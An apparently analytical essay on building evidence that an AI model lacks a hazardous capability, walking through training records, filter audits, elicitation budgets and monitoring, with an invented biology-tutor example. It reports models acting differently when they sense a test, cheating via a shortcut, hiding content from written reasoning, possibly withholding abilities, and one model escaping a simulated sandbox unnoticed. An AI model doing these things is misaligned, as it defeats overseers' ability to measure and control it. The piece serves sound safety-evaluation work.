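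A model may suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests, and a judge scored how far any awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. The score passed the threshold in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

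*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows, in a small experiment, that a current model can behave quite differently when told about a test. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work tentative. It covers only one environment, and it concerns cheating, so it doesn't show that the model would hide a dangerous skill.

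Reading the model's reasoning offers only partial protection. AISI found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. It is unknown how often they leave content out without being instructed to.

These problems make evidence about training data more valuable, because a training record doesn't depend on how the model behaves during a test. Further training also gives fairly robust evidence, since a model that has only been withholding an ability tends to recover it after training on very few examples.

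### A graded standard

In safety engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this form. The first claim in its argument about misaligned models is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Its limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger and awareness of tests is more common than the company believes.

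A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability because of its training data can take the same form. Each item in the table rules out a different innocent-looking explanation for a low score but leaves another open.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it rules out | Rival explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A training record from the first step | The base model, or some other early stage, trained on the hazardous documents | The filter missed many of them |
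| 2. An audit of the filter's error rate | The filter missed many of them | The few it missed, or permitted documents, taught the model enough |
| 3. Comparison with a matched model trained without the data | What the filter missed made a large difference | The released model is hiding the ability or could easily gain it |
| 4. Elicitation at a stated budget | The ability appears with that much effort | A user has more resources or a better method |
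| 5. Monitoring in use | Frequent misuse is going unnoticed | The monitors miss some misuse, or users run their own copies |

Elicitation means a serious attempt to bring out an ability, using prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The first two items support the data claim, the third connects the data to the capability, and the fourth tests the capability itself. A developer with a very weak model might reasonably skip the record and rely on elicitation alone. For a strong model, the whole argument would then depend on a test that can only give a lower bound on what the model can do.

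### An invented example: the biology tutor

Suppose a developer offers universities a biology tutor with 8 billion weights. The developer says the tutor cannot meaningfully help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, because it never learned from hazardous virology.

The developer pretrained the tutor from random weights on 500 million documents, minus those its filter removed, and kept a signed record of every step with a system like Training Witnesses. In the *DETER* experiment, 2.09 million tokens were enough to undo the strongest protection. A single pretraining step could contain that many tokens, so a small random sample of steps would almost certainly miss them. The verifier therefore replays the final stretch of training in full, because late text tends to leave the clearest trace, and samples the rest. It also asks which model wrote the tutor's practice conversations and searches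 those conversations for hazardous material.

The filter removed 40 million documents, and experts who read a sample of them estimate that 200,000 were hazardous. Hazardous documents are too rare for a random sample of the remaining 460 million to show how many the filter missed. If the experts read 10,000 and found none, the 95% upper bound on the hazardous share would be about 0.03%, which still allows 138,000 hazardous documents.

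A better audit measures how often the filter misses a document that it should catch. Outside experts collect 1,000 hazardous documents without using the developer's list of terms and run them through the filter, which catches 970. If these are typical, the number left in the corpus is about

200,000 × 0.03 / 0.97 ≈ 6,200

That is a quarter as many documents as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models, although here they are spread thinly through a huge corpus. The developer can say that the filter removed about 97% of the documents of the kinds the experts collected, but it can no longer say that the tutor "never" learned from hazardous virology. The filter might miss a much higher share of foreign-language papers and scanned theses, so the experts should include these in their collection.

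To find out whether the 6,200 documents matter, the developer needs a similar model trained without them. The developer can't remove documents it hasn't found, but a much broader filter will catch most of them, along with much harmless biology. The developer trains three models with a billion weights each: one on everything, one on the tutor's filtered corpus, and one on a corpus with virology and all neighbouring subjects removed. On 870 four-option questions about related but harmless knowledge, the models score 45%, 30% and 28% respectively.

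The first score shows that the questions can detect the knowledge when a model has it. Without that score, the two low scores might only mean that models of this size can't answer such questions. The gap between the second and third scores could easily be chance, since two equally good models will often differ by up to 4 points on 870 questions. When the developer then applies the relearning test, the second and third models improve at about the same rate, so the second model seems to have learned little from the missed documents.

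The tutor is eight times as large as these models. Roland and colleagues found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models, up to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging. But a larger model might also learn more from 6,200 documents, or infer more from permitted ones, so the tutor itself still has to be tested.

**Elicitation.** The developer gives an outside team the weights and publishes the team's budget: four specialists for six weeks, 300 million tokens of relevant papers, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Published budgets range from half a million tokens in the GRAM experiments to 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so a reader can't judge a claim of resistance without knowing how many tokens the team had.

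The team starts with a few correct demonstrations, which raise the tutor's score from 31% to 33%. A jump to 60% would have suggested that it had been holding back. The score reaches 38% after the full run, and 80% when the team then puts the relevant papers in the prompt.

The last result contradicts the claim as the developer worded it, since a user who already has the papers does get help. To measure how much that help matters, the developer could give two groups of biology graduates the same papers and a harmless task of similar difficulty, and let only one group use the tutor. If both groups do about equally well, the developer can defend a claim that the tutor adds little to what the papers provide. If the tutor's group does much better, evidence about training data will not make the claim defensible, and the developer will need other safeguards, such as circuit breaking or restrictions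 on who may use the tutor.

**Monitoring.** While the tutor runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can check conversations for signs of misuse. This covers some of what the elicitation team could not, such as users with unexpected methods and differences between the tutor's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In a recent AISI experiment, the monitor had access to an agent's actions but not its reasoning. When Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the most weakly protected simulated sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs. A tutor that only answers questions should be easier to monitor than an agent, because any hazardous help has to appear in its answers. But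 a patient user could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and spread them over several accounts.

If the developer publishes the weights, it loses this last item completely. Users can fine-tune their own copies, connect them to a search engine and supply any papers they like, and the developer can't recall the model if someone finds a better method. The elicitation team should then treat fine-tuning and supplied documents together as the normal case, since that combination defeated every model in *Deep Ignorance*. The developer's claim should also state the budget the team used and the date, because the methods and documents available to users will improve after release.
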